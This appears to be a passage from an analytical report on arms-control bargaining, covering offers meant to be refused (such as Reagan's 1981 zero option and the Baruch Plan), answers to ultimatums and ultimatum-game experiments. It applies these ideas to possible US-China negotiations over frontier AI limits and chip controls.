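An offer meant to be refused is one whose author expects a refusal and prefers it to acceptance. Many of the officers behind Japan's 1934 demand for equal naval limits wanted to leave the treaty anyway and probably welcomed the refusal. Hughes, in contrast, wanted the other navies to accept his 1921 offer.

An offer meant to be refused can look the same as one from a country that wants an agreement. Suppose country A in the waiting-period example proposes a one-month wait, which would leave B worse off if it accepted. A may sincerely want that wait and have misjudged what B needs. The figure may be an anchor, an extreme opening offer that pulls the final terms toward it, perhaps to three months instead of four. Or A may be bluffing, threatening to walk away from anything longer than a month when it would in fact stay. In all three cases A wants an agreement.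 The offer is meant to be refused only if A has secretly decided that it would rather keep racing than wait at all.

When an offer is refused, the country that made it can blame the other side for the failure of the talks and use that as an excuse to keep building. It can also show voters or allies that it tried to negotiate, without giving anything up. Exchanging proposals also takes time, which helps a country that is catching up or about to finish a new system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use arms talks to pursue such competitive aims. The existence of talks is therefore poor evidence that two countries are cooperating.

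### When a refusal is worth more than a deal

Suppose a government would rather keep building than accept a broad limit. It values the limit at 2 points and a quiet failure of the talks at 3. If it proposes the limit and the other side publicly refuses, it gains an extra point because the other side takes the blame, for a total of 4. It could instead make a modest offer, worth 3.5 points to it, that the other side is certain to accept.

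If the other side has a probability *q* of accepting the broad limit, the insincere offer is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q* on average. This is more than the 3.5 from a modest deal only if *q* is below 25%. The insincere offer is worth 3.8 at a 10% chance of acceptance and 3.2 at 40%. If no modest deal were available, the alternative would be a quiet failure worth 3, and the insincere offer would be better if *q* were below 50%.

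The extra point from a refusal depends on whether observers believe the offer is sincere. If they don't, and a refusal adds only 0.4, the insincere offer is worth at most 3.4, and the government should make the modest offer instead.

The calculation can also go wrong if the other side's interests change. Suppose the government put the chance of acceptance at 5% and expected 3.9 points from making the offer. Then new leaders take over in the rival country, or the race becomes too expensive for it, and the chance rises to 60%. The offer is now worth 2.8 points, less than the 3 the government would have had by proposing nothing. It could withdraw the offer, but it would then be blamed itself. If the blame took away 1.5 points, withdrawing would leave it with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by signing the agreement it didn't want.

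### The joker

A government gains from a refusal only if the public finds its proposal fair and its rival cannot accept it. In *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (1960), Nogee argued that both superpowers had become skilled at writing such proposals. Each plan they had put forward since 1945 combined popular measures with at least one clause that the other side could not accept. Nogee called this clause the "joker". He and John Spanier later wrote a book about this gamesmanship, *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962).

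In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the great powers cut their troops by a third. Because the Soviet army was so much larger, an equal percentage cut would have left the Western powers permanently weaker. In May 1955, Moscow dropped the percentage and accepted almost exactly the ceilings the West had suggested, including 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, China and the United States. But it now wanted countries to close their military bases abroad, which would have broken up NATO.

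The United States made a similar move a year later. When Soviet negotiators pressed for the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million, Washington rejected it and asked for 2.5 million. The American delegate, Harold Stassen, explained that the West had offered the lower figure under conditions that Moscow did not accept.

In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let international monitors on its territory supervise a ban on nuclear tests. The United States accepted a ban in principle, but only if both sides also stopped producing nuclear material for weapons, which was harder to check and which Moscow was known to oppose. Washington did not officially drop this condition until early 1959.

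Jokers help explain how the two sides could keep getting closer without agreeing, since each could give up an old joker once it had added a new one. Nogee did not think all of them were deliberate. Some may have been bargaining points, and others may have come from unsettled disputes within a government.

Nogee found the pattern clearer in Soviet plans than in Western ones, but could not check this against Soviet records. According to a Cold War analysis that the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, both superpowers publicly proposed terms they knew the other would reject. It adds that the Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, met in secret, so nobody in the West could be sure whether Soviet leaders wanted an agreement.

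### The zero option

The best-documented case is an offer the United States made in 1981. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles of similar range, starting in late 1983, and to seek an arms control agreement in the meantime. Most would be slow cruise missiles, but 108 would be Pershing IIs, which were fast and very accurate.

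NATO governments thought the new missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out a treaty that would cancel them all, according to *The zero option and NATO’s dual-track decision*. They did not expect to face that choice. Barton, in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, reports that a confidential NATO document called the complete elimination of such missiles "highly unlikely".

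Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, as huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against the missiles. By the autumn the allies had agreed on a position called "zero plus". NATO would name elimination as its final goal but also accept equal numbers above zero. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control, wanted to offer only zero. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that this was not negotiable and would look like propaganda or a cover for an arms buildup.

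Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put Perle's case to the National Security Council on 13 October. If the Soviets refused, he argued, they would take the blame, and the Europeans would have no real alternative to the missiles. If the Soviets accepted, the United States would regain the balance it had lost.

Reagan chose Perle's version and announced it on 18 November 1981, at an hour that suited European audiences. British officials had expected zero plus and learned of the change that day. Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped all its SS-20s and its older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. The Soviet Union would therefore have given up missiles already in the field to stop a deployment planned for two years later. Fischer recounts in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative* that Soviet officials rejected the offer at once as a "propaganda ploy".

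### What the Americans wanted

Several insiders later described the zero option as an offer meant to be refused. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes Thomas Graham, an official at the American arms control agency, who called it "a formula for stalemate". Graham said the real aim was for the talks to fail and the deployments to go ahead. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew first-hand that some of its designers expected the Soviets to refuse, which would let them deploy the missiles. Perle recalled that Weinberger had at first opposed the idea because he feared the Soviets would accept it.

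The negotiators' instructions support this reading, because they contained no fallback position. Peter Swiers, who worked on the proposal at the State Department, said in an oral history published by ADST, an association for diplomatic history, that he remembered an even blunter first version. The delegation was to present the offer, go home if the Soviets turned it down, and let the deployment begin. Someone then added an instruction to listen to the Soviet reply as well, which kept the talks going.

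In a later article for Boston Review, Wittner notes that other officials denied that intent, although all of them linked the proposal to the protests. The case for Reagan's sincerity is fairly strong. Fischer shows that Reagan found nuclear weapons repugnant and called for eliminating them about 150 times as president, against the advice of nearly everyone around him. According to the State Department history *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, Reagan wanted either meaningful reductions or no agreement at all.

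Perle's position is less clear than his reputation suggests. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes him as confident that nobody could negotiate the zero option. But Barton finds that he was ambivalent about the missiles, which he thought too few to matter much and politically damaging. Perle expected a refusal, but he might not have minded acceptance much. British officials had more to lose from acceptance, because they thought NATO needed the missiles even if every SS-20 disappeared. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher hoped the zero option would fail but praised it in public, partly to keep American help in excluding Britain's own nuclear force from the talks.

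The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, seems to have treated zero as an anchor. He told TIME that the delegation had needed an opening position short enough for one paragraph of a speech. In the summer of 1982, he and the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, without authority from their governments. The United States would give up the Pershing IIs, and each side would keep an equal number of other missiles. Reagan was open to it until the Pentagon attacked it, and Kvitsinsky did not raise it again.

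Swiers gives two reasons for the rejection of that compromise, other than the insincerity it seems to suggest. First, a complete ban would be easier to verify than a ceiling, because a single missile would prove a violation and inspectors would not have to count mobile missiles, which is difficult. Second, the allies had publicly committed themselves to zero at Washington's request. A few years earlier, President Jimmy Carter had embarrassed West Germany by abandoning the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that its chancellor had reluctantly supported.

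The testimony of Graham and MacEachin is good evidence about the people who drafted the offer, but it does not settle what Reagan wanted. Memory is also unreliable. In his oral history, Graham places Reagan's announcement at a college in Illinois in 1982, but Reagan made it in Washington in 1981. Some of the drafters probably meant the offer to be refused, but Reagan would probably have been glad to see it accepted.

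### How Moscow came to accept

At first events went as the drafters had hoped. The Soviets kept refusing, and in March 1983, under pressure from the allies, Reagan offered equal numbers above zero, which they also refused. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to end an arms race that was ruining the Soviet economy. He once described the Pershing IIs as a gun pressed to his country's temple. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he accepted the elimination of these missiles in Europe, but only if Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defense research program. In a 1988 interview for WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, Perle called the concession a lure to stop SDI.

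Reagan would not limit SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union had to sign a separate missile treaty soon if it wanted further agreements before Reagan left office. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, add that Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. On 26 February the Politburo agreed to seek a separate treaty, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

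Washington now faced the problem in the model. Secretary of State George Shultz, Haig's successor, said that taking back the offer after defending it for so long would be "political dynamite". American negotiators asked for more instead, and Gorbachev conceded most of it. He agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. To do so, he had to keep his military chiefs out of the discussion. He also accepted more extensive inspections than Washington was ready to allow on its own side.

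Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States destroyed 846. Thatcher later admitted she had supported the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it.

The deal Gorbachev accepted was better for Moscow than the 1981 offer because the Americans now had missiles in place to give up. The earlier refusal had allowed the United States to deploy the Pershing IIs, which gave the Soviets a reason to want the treaty. *Reagan's Zero Option*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, treats the outcome as proof that the experts who had dismissed the offer were wrong. Wittner credits the protest movement, which influenced Congress, the allies and Gorbachev. The missiles and the protests probably both mattered. In either case, those who had counted on a permanent refusal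 misjudged how far Soviet interests could change in six years.

### Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In January 1986 Gorbachev made his own offer, to eliminate all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of 1999. The superpowers would first halve their long-range arsenals and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join in the second stage. The plan also required a ban on weapons in space, which Reagan was bound to see as an attack on SDI.

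The plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton cite an account by Gorbachev's spokesman, who said the planners thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse but expected a propaganda success. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional army. Weinberger had made a similar case for the zero option, arguing that the United States would gain whether the Soviets accepted or refused.

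Gorbachev meant the offer seriously, and he used it to commit his generals to deep cuts. But he announced it publicly a day after sending it to Reagan, which made it look like a stunt. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2016), the head of the American arms control agency calls the plan "largely propaganda", and Weinberger advises Reagan not to change the American position.

Reagan took a different view. He wrote in his diary that the two sides should say they shared the goal and work out the details, which would show whether the offer was a stunt. His formal reply addressed only medium-range missiles, on which the two sides signed a treaty the next year. Gorbachev thought Washington had ignored the rest of his offer and asked visiting members of Congress why nobody would test him by accepting.

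American officials working on a serious reply also worried about appearances. In the White House memo *Additional INF Options*, Linhard and Lehman (1986) required each proposal to be presentable in public, look fair, and lead quickly to zero. A government's attention to public opinion is therefore poor evidence that it does not want a deal.

### The Baruch Plan

Historians still dispute the motives behind the first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working. Baruch added that no country should be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

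The Soviet Union was known to oppose any weakening of the veto. It proposed instead to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons first and set up controls later. This would have disarmed the only country that had the bomb without any assurance that others were not building it. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could still veto it in the Security Council.

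Nogee treats the veto clause as a joker, a term included so that the other side would refuse. It may instead have been a bargaining point that the Americans would have dropped, although they never offered to. The plan did not need the clause, because the UN Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against a violator. Nogee also points out that the plan would have stopped Soviet research while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb.

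Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, considers the Baruch Plan a good-faith effort that turned into propaganda by early 1947. In October 1945, American military chiefs had advised President Harry Truman to seek international control of the bomb urgently, because other countries would eventually build one and no defense was in sight. This advice suggests that Washington would have preferred acceptance, at least at first. The plan was therefore probably a sincere offer, but on terms that made refusal very likely.

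The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose the United States offered to delete its largest models once inspectors were working in every country. American researchers would still know how to rebuild them, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that both sides were giving up the same thing, even if the offer was sincere.

Wheeler reports that NSC 68, a secret American strategy paper from 1950, required officials to propose only agreements that the United States could live with if the Soviets accepted. This rule was a useful safeguard against offers meant to be refused, but Thatcher did not apply it when she praised the zero option.

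### Signs of an insincere offer

Outsiders cannot observe what a government prefers, so they must infer it from the text of its offer and from its actions. Each of the signs they usually look for has misled observers or could have.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The offer has a clause that the other side has always rejected | The veto clause in the Baruch Plan | The author may really need the clause. Moscow resisted inspections for decades and accepted them in 1987 |
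| The recipient carries most of the burden | The zero option | The Soviet Union signed a treaty under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States |
| The author goes public before testing the idea in private | Gorbachev's plan of 1986 | Leaders may want to commit their own officials, and Hughes also surprised his audience |
| Negotiators have no fallback position | The American instructions of 1981 | A complete ban can be easier to check than a ceiling |
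| The author keeps building during the talks | NATO's missile program | The new weapons may be a source of leverage |
| The author retreats when the other side moves closer | The American reversal on troop ceilings in 1956 | The author may have made the earlier offer under other conditions |

The last sign is the most informative because it shows what the side that made the offer does when acceptance becomes possible. But it appears only after the recipient has moved toward accepting, so a government that refuses at once learns very little. Records of private discussions are better evidence, although they usually become public long after the talks, and the participants may still disagree about what they wanted.

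### Reading the motives behind AI proposals

By early December 2026, no record or insider account had emerged of anyone making an AI proposal in the hope that it would be refused. Officials and commentators allege such motives, but nobody has shown that the allegations are true. The lack of evidence does not prove good faith, because no limit has been proposed and there has been little to refuse.

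Chinese demands for relief from chip controls look somewhat like a joker, a condition added to an offer so that the other side will reject it. Beijing can say it supports AI safety and then ask for something that Washington will not give, as its delegates did at Geneva in 2024. But China would gain a great deal if the United States agreed, so the demand is probably sincere. It is harder to know whether China would discuss limits after getting the chips.

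In September 2026, China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with export controls off the agenda. This is mild evidence that it does not raise export controls only to block discussion. However, Beijing gave up little by agreeing to the channel, and it might behave differently if Washington proposed a real limit.

Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as "a trap," which is a different suspicion, because someone who sets a trap wants the other side to accept. In 1964 the United States offered to freeze the number of long-range missiles and bombers while it was far ahead. Wheeler counts this among the proposals that would have helped Washington whether or not Moscow agreed. Such a freeze can benefit the side proposing it even if the other side publicly refuses, but benefit it more if the other side accepts. A Chinese official could reject an AI freeze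 for the same reason the Soviets rejected that one, without believing that the Americans were only pretending to want it.

Countries have also long proposed limits that would restrict only a rival. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes that Moscow, usually behind in technology, often called for bans on weapons it did not have, while the United States often called for freezes that would preserve its lead. An AI limit can favor either side. If the United States and China each promised to shut down a third of their AI chips, the agreement would resemble the Soviet troop proposal of 1948. If the United States had 72 units of computing power and China had 10, roughly the proportions in which they have added it since 2022, they would keep 48 and about 7. By contrast, a ban in mid-2025 on training above 10²⁶ operations would have restrained American developers but no known Chinese one.

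A government that calls for such a limit may be hoping that others will refuse, or it may want the advantage the limit would give it. Other governments can learn more by seeing whether it will discuss a version that requires it to give something up too. A flat refusal would suggest that it cares more about the advantage or the publicity than about safety, though it might also be holding out for better terms.

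Governments could use research proposals to make insincere offers. Scher and colleagues want governments to accept their treaty, but a president who didn't want it could still announce support for its ban on large training runs, knowing that China would be very unlikely to accept inspectors with access to its data centers. The announcement would please voters who are worried about AI, and American companies could keep developing frontier AI after China refused.

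Such a president would risk China accepting the offer. If China had a 10% chance of accepting, the offer would be worth 3.8 in the model. A serious accident, or a chip shortage that convinced Beijing it could not catch up, might raise that chance to 40%. The offer would then be worth 3.2, less than the 3.5 from a modest offer. Soviet interests took years to change after 1981, but interests in AI could change much faster, since a single model, Mythos, revived both governments' interest in an emergency channel.

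## Answering a final offer from the weaker side

No government has made a final offer on limits to frontier AI. If one comes, it may well be from the United States, which has more chips and stronger models, and China would have to answer it. In the waiting-period example, suppose country A, which is ahead, proposes a wait of two and a half months and says it will not discuss any other figure. The deal would be worth 7 points to A and 1.5 to B, and both would get zero if the talks failed. B can accept, refuse, or choose among several answers in between, some of which would show whether A's offer is really final.

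### Accepting all or part of the offer

B should accept if it is fairly sure that A will walk away. Refusing makes sense only if A might make a better offer. If that offer were a four-month wait, worth 6 points to B, B would need more than a 25% chance of getting it to justify refusing.

By accepting, B shows that it can live with a wait as short as two and a half months, and A may return later with another demand. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that threats often fail because the target expects punishment even if it complies. The book's cases are the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, but a Chinese official could likewise worry that China would accept a limit and still remain under chip controls. Accepting is safer for B if A has to deliver its side of the bargain early, or if B can stop complying when A fails to deliver.

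B could also accept in principle and negotiate the details. In the example, inspections lower B's payoff by 6 points. If B agreed to the wait but persuaded A to use sealed instruments instead of visiting inspectors, and this reduced the loss to 4 points, the same wait would be worth 3.5 points to B. This approach works best when A has announced a single figure and left the rest open. B can hardly object to the figure after telling A it is acceptable. B may also use the approach to stall, which A can test by setting a date for settling the details.

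Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that when a state offers a compromise, its opponent thinks it would concede even more, but that states make such offers anyway. If B answers A's final offer with a counter-offer of four months, A may guess that B would take three. A counter-offer is most useful when B doubts that A's offer is final and can give a reason for its own figure that A can check.

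Finally, B can accept the parts it likes and leave out the others. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy two messages. In the first, he asked for a promise not to invade Cuba, and in the second, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first and privately promised to remove the missiles. This method works if the parts are valuable on their own, and it shows the other side which demands are the obstacle.

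Accepting most of a final offer fails if the side that made it wants a refusal. In July 1914, Serbia accepted most of an Austro-Hungarian ultimatum but would not let Austrian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its territory. Austria-Hungary declared war three days later. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* gives this ultimatum as an example of demands made harsh in the hope that a refusal would justify war. Serbia's reply did at least make Austria-Hungary look like the side that wanted war.

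### Delay, allies and refusal

Whether B should delay depends on how its no-deal outcome is changing. B may gain by waiting if it expects new chip factories to raise that outcome from 0 to 3 points within a year, because A would then have to offer more than three months. If B is about to lose access to rented chips, it should settle now. Delay therefore suggests that the recipient expects its no-deal outcome to improve, although it may only mean that its officials cannot agree.

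The other side can also run out of patience. In October 2017, the Spanish government gave Catalonia's leaders several deadlines to abandon their campaign for independence, and they repeatedly stalled or gave ambiguous answers. According to the think tank HCSS, its researcher Tim Sweijs, who had just finished a dissertation on ultimatums, told an interviewer that both sides in such conflicts push to the edge and then step back. But a week after the interview, Catalonia's parliament declared independence and Madrid imposed direct rule.

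Sweijs considered foreign support very important for the weaker side. The Catalans found little, but Indonesia had more success in the 1940s. The Netherlands issued several ultimata to its rebellious colony and followed them with military force, but gave way under international pressure. Piedmont, a small Italian kingdom, had arranged French help before Austria demanded in 1859 that it disarm. Piedmont refused, and Austria lost the ensuing war and most of Lombardy. Allies help most if they are willing to give something up to support the recipient of an ultimatum. A recipient that spends the time before a deadline looking for allies also shows that it doubts it can hold out alone.

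The recipient can improve its no-deal outcome on its own, for instance by stockpiling whatever the other side threatens to cut off. This takes time, so it works better before an ultimatum than after one. To get better terms, the recipient also has to let the other side see the improvement, and the other side may then try to undo it.

B's remaining option is to refuse, which is clearly right if the offer is worse than no deal. But B should not refuse just because it expects a better offer to follow. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, modeled a country that makes an offer without knowing how well the recipient would do in a war. If the country were known to raise its offer after a refusal, every recipient would refuse, including those that preferred the first offer to war. A refusal would then reveal nothing about the recipient's strength, and the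 country would have no reason to offer more. In the model, recipients that prefer the offer to war therefore accept it immediately, and the others immediately fight.

The model assumes that the sides lose something by waiting and that nothing done during the talks changes what either would get without a deal. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A country can keep developing AI while it negotiates, and six months of new chips or models could considerably change what it would get without a deal.

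### Why people refuse offers that would benefit them

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would keep almost everything, like the leader making a final offer in the earlier example.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 21 pairs divided sums of up to 10 German marks. The average offer was 37% of the money, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and the other players rejected five of the 21 offers.

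Later experiments have mostly confirmed these results. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013), Güth and Kocher report that proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, which responders almost always accept. Acceptance falls quickly as offers get smaller and approaches zero for offers below 20%. In 2004, Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of about 40% and a rejection rate of about 16%.

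Most of these experiments used small sums, and rejecting 1% of ten dollars is much easier than rejecting 1% of ten million. Earlier researchers had raised the stakes from $10 to $100 and seen little change. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in villages in northeast India. They designed the game to produce many low offers, which are otherwise too rare to study. As the sum grew, people rejected the same percentage less often, and rejections approached zero at the highest stakes.

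People seem to reject low offers mainly because they resent getting less than the proposer, but circumstances can change which differences they resent. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much, proposers offered about a third instead of half. Responders accepted almost every offer when proposers could avoid learning what the responder would earn.

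Some rejections are meant to influence future offers. In one version of the game, a few responders rejected offers they could not see. Güth and Kocher attribute this to a kind of solidarity, in which responders occasionally punish proposers to keep exploitation from getting worse. Responders as a group do benefit from a reputation for rejecting offers, because people reject low offers often enough that a proposer earns the most by offering 40% to 50%.

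In the waiting-period example, B would get 1.5 of a total of 8.5 points, or about 18%, and most people in laboratory experiments would reject that. By refusing, B could punish A with a loss of 7 points while losing only 1.5 itself. But governments have no common unit for measuring each other's gains, so China might see an American offer as insulting while American officials thought it generous.

Other differences between governments and laboratory subjects could make refusal either more or less likely. The stakes in a treaty are enormous, which should make refusal less likely. Governments also have time to calm down, and in one experiment a compulsory cooling-off period reduced the rejection of unfair offers. But governments meet again and have to explain themselves to their publics, which could make them refuse more often than the players in these experiments, who are usually anonymous strangers.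 People in the laboratory also accept low offers less often as they gain experience. The experiments therefore cannot be used to predict how often governments will refuse, but they show that a recipient may reject an offer that would benefit it, especially if the offer looks like exploitation.

### How often ultimata succeed

In *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, Sweijs collected 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020, all of which threatened violence. He divides them into four types: the dictate, the conditional declaration of war, the bluff and the brinkmanship ultimatum. In a 2017 interview, he classed Madrid's demands on Catalonia as a brinkmanship ultimatum because the stronger side was pressing for cooperation and hoping to avoid large-scale force.

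The recipients complied in almost half of the 87 cases. In most of the cases that escalated, the issuer still got what it demanded. Sweijs said in the interview, when he had 86 cases, that the issuer prevailed in nine out of ten, but it is unclear whether he meant all the cases or only those in which the recipient had first refused. On either reading, refusing an ultimatum often led to the same result as complying, with greater losses.

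Other studies find lower rates of compliance. Sechser examined 210 military threats from 1918 to 2001, most of which had no explicit deadline, and found full compliance in 41%. Pauly puts the success rate of strong states at about a third, close to the 35% that *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) reports for demands for change. The studies count different things, so comparing their figures does not show that adding a deadline makes a threat more effective.

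Strength helps less than one would expect. In Sechser's data, countries making threats got full compliance 36% of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than the target did, and 60% of the time when they spent less. One reason may be that weak countries make threats only when they have a good chance of success. Sechser suggests in *Goliath's Curse* that targets may also resist powerful countries to protect their reputations, since giving in could make them look like easy victims for the next demand. The stronger side can make up for this by demanding less or offering a payment, but a very strong country tends to misjudge how much is needed.

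The weaker side's answer also depends on what is demanded. Haun argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that there are clear limits to what a strong country can demand from a weak one. The book's introduction explains that states will reject demands that threaten their survival or their control over their own policy, as Saddam Hussein did when the United States told him to leave Iraq in 2003. A demand for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers would be much milder, but Beijing might still regard it as a threat to its sovereignty. Haun recommends giving weak leaders a way to save face, and an agreement that admitted inspectors to both countries on the same day would be easier for Beijing to defend at home.

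Ultimatums do not seem to make war more likely. Fey and Kenkel found that war broke out in 8 of 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and 49 of 344 without one (14%). But governments choose when to issue ultimatums, so these figures do not show that issuing one in a given crisis would be harmless.

All of these figures come from threats of force. The United States is much more likely to threaten China with tighter chip controls than with an attack, and a country that rejects an economic threat does not risk conquest. China should therefore find it easier to refuse than most countries in these datasets did.

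### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

In the spring of 1955, the Soviet Union answered Western disarmament demands by accepting most of them. It was negotiating in London with the United States, Britain, France and Canada in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. The Western countries wanted ceilings on the size of armies, a ban on nuclear weapons only after most of the troop cuts were complete, and international inspectors. These demands were not an ultimatum, but the West had repeated them for a long time and Moscow had kept refusing.

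On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted the Western troop ceilings and much of the Western timetable. It also proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, to give warning of a surprise attack. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the offer looked "too good to be true". On 18 May James Wadsworth, the American deputy representative, welcomed the Soviet acceptance of so many Western ideas.

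The talks then paused for a summit in Geneva in July, where President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its military sites from the air. When the subcommittee resumed, the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on every substantive position the United States had taken before Geneva, which in effect withdrew the terms Moscow had just accepted.

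Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. His evidence includes declassified records of National Security Council meetings and memos from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. He calls this case Deadlock, because Washington preferred continuing to arm even to an agreement that both sides kept. No Soviet concession within the existing proposals could have solved that problem. Scholars had often treated the arms race as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint but each is tempted to cheat.

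A rival explanation is that American leaders misread the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles tended to see Soviet concessions as signs of weakness, so a longer series of conciliatory steps might have changed his mind. Evangelista doubts such explanations and puts more weight on the groups within each government that favored building weapons.

The Soviet text also gave Washington some legitimate reasons to hesitate. In it, Moscow acknowledged that a country could secretly make nuclear weapons that inspectors might not find, a serious problem for a plan to ban them. Moscow also called for closing foreign bases, the clause that Nogee considered the joker. These concerns could justify further bargaining over inspections and bases, but they are less convincing as grounds for withdrawing from every earlier position, including the troop ceilings. Evangelista's account therefore seems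 more persuasive, though it is more informative about American motives than about whether Moscow would have kept the agreement.

The Soviet Union learned more by accepting so much than it would have by refusing, and it won some favorable publicity, but it did not get a treaty. China could use the same method if an American president proposed a ban on large training runs, expecting it to refuse. It could accept the ban in principle and offer to begin talks on inspectors at once. A president who wanted a deal would then start negotiating, and one who did not would have to find a new objection.

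### China's answers to chip controls

China's responses to American chip controls show how it might answer a final offer on AI limits, because the controls put it in a similar position. The controls are not such an offer themselves, since the United States has not promised to lift them if China accepts a limit. China's responses have different effects on where it would stand if there is no deal.

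China's longest-running response has been to make its own chips, but Huawei is still so far behind Nvidia that this has improved China's position only a little. Renting chips abroad has probably helped more, although the November rule shows how easily Washington can restrict it. That Chinese developers rent at all also shows they still need more computing power than they can get at home.

Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which is harder to explain. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell, and discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may be accepting slower AI development now to guarantee customers for Huawei later. Buyers may also fear that Washington will change its policy again and leave them with chips they cannot replace.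 Either way, permission to buy H200s is not worth much as an American concession.

China's mineral controls work differently, because they mainly hurt the other side. At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths and on some goods that foreign companies make with them. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. Washington had backed down on the ownership rule after China's threat, but it kept its main chip controls.

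The earlier example shows how these responses differ. In it, a leader and a follower divide a deal worth 10 points, and the leader has imposed a control on chips.

| | No-deal outcomes (leader, follower) | Joint gain from a deal | Nash division |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the chip control | 2.5 and 0 | 7.5 | 6.25 and 3.75 |
| The follower replaces the lost chips | 2.5 and 1 | 6.5 | 5.75 and 4.25 |
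| The follower bans mineral exports instead | 1.5 and −0.5 | 9 | 6 and 4 |

Both responses get the follower better terms, but replacing the chips reduces what the two sides can gain from an agreement, while the mineral ban increases it.

Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. This could win China the kind of foreign support that Sweijs thinks a weaker side needs, though it does not give China more chips. A country that relies on Chinese models has less reason to help Washington enforce its controls. But American companies can study the models too, so China is also sharing its work with competitors.

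These measures could make China more or less willing to negotiate. A better no-deal outcome lets China insist on better terms, but it might still want a limit if its leaders feared an accident. A chip shortage could make a limit more attractive to China, or it could convince Beijing that American safety proposals are part of the same campaign against China. If McGuire is right that Beijing is confident it can catch up, its leaders' expectations matter more than their present supply of chips.

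Pressure over minerals led to a truce in 2025, and in 2026 China joined the AI dialogue while the chip controls remained in place. Neither event shows that chip pressure has made China more willing to limit AI development, or that China's countermeasures have made it less willing. Open-weight models could make it harder for China to accept a rule that developers must keep dangerous models from criminals. Such a rule would be difficult to combine with free downloads, so China would have to give up a source of influence abroad, which a limit on training alone would not require.

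### What countries without frontier developers can do

Smaller countries may also receive final offers, from Washington, Beijing or both. *Contra Schelling* argues that overlapping economic ties now make it harder for a leading power to coerce others, and stop countries from dividing neatly into two camps. Those ties give smaller countries some room to bargain but also expose them to pressure from both sides.

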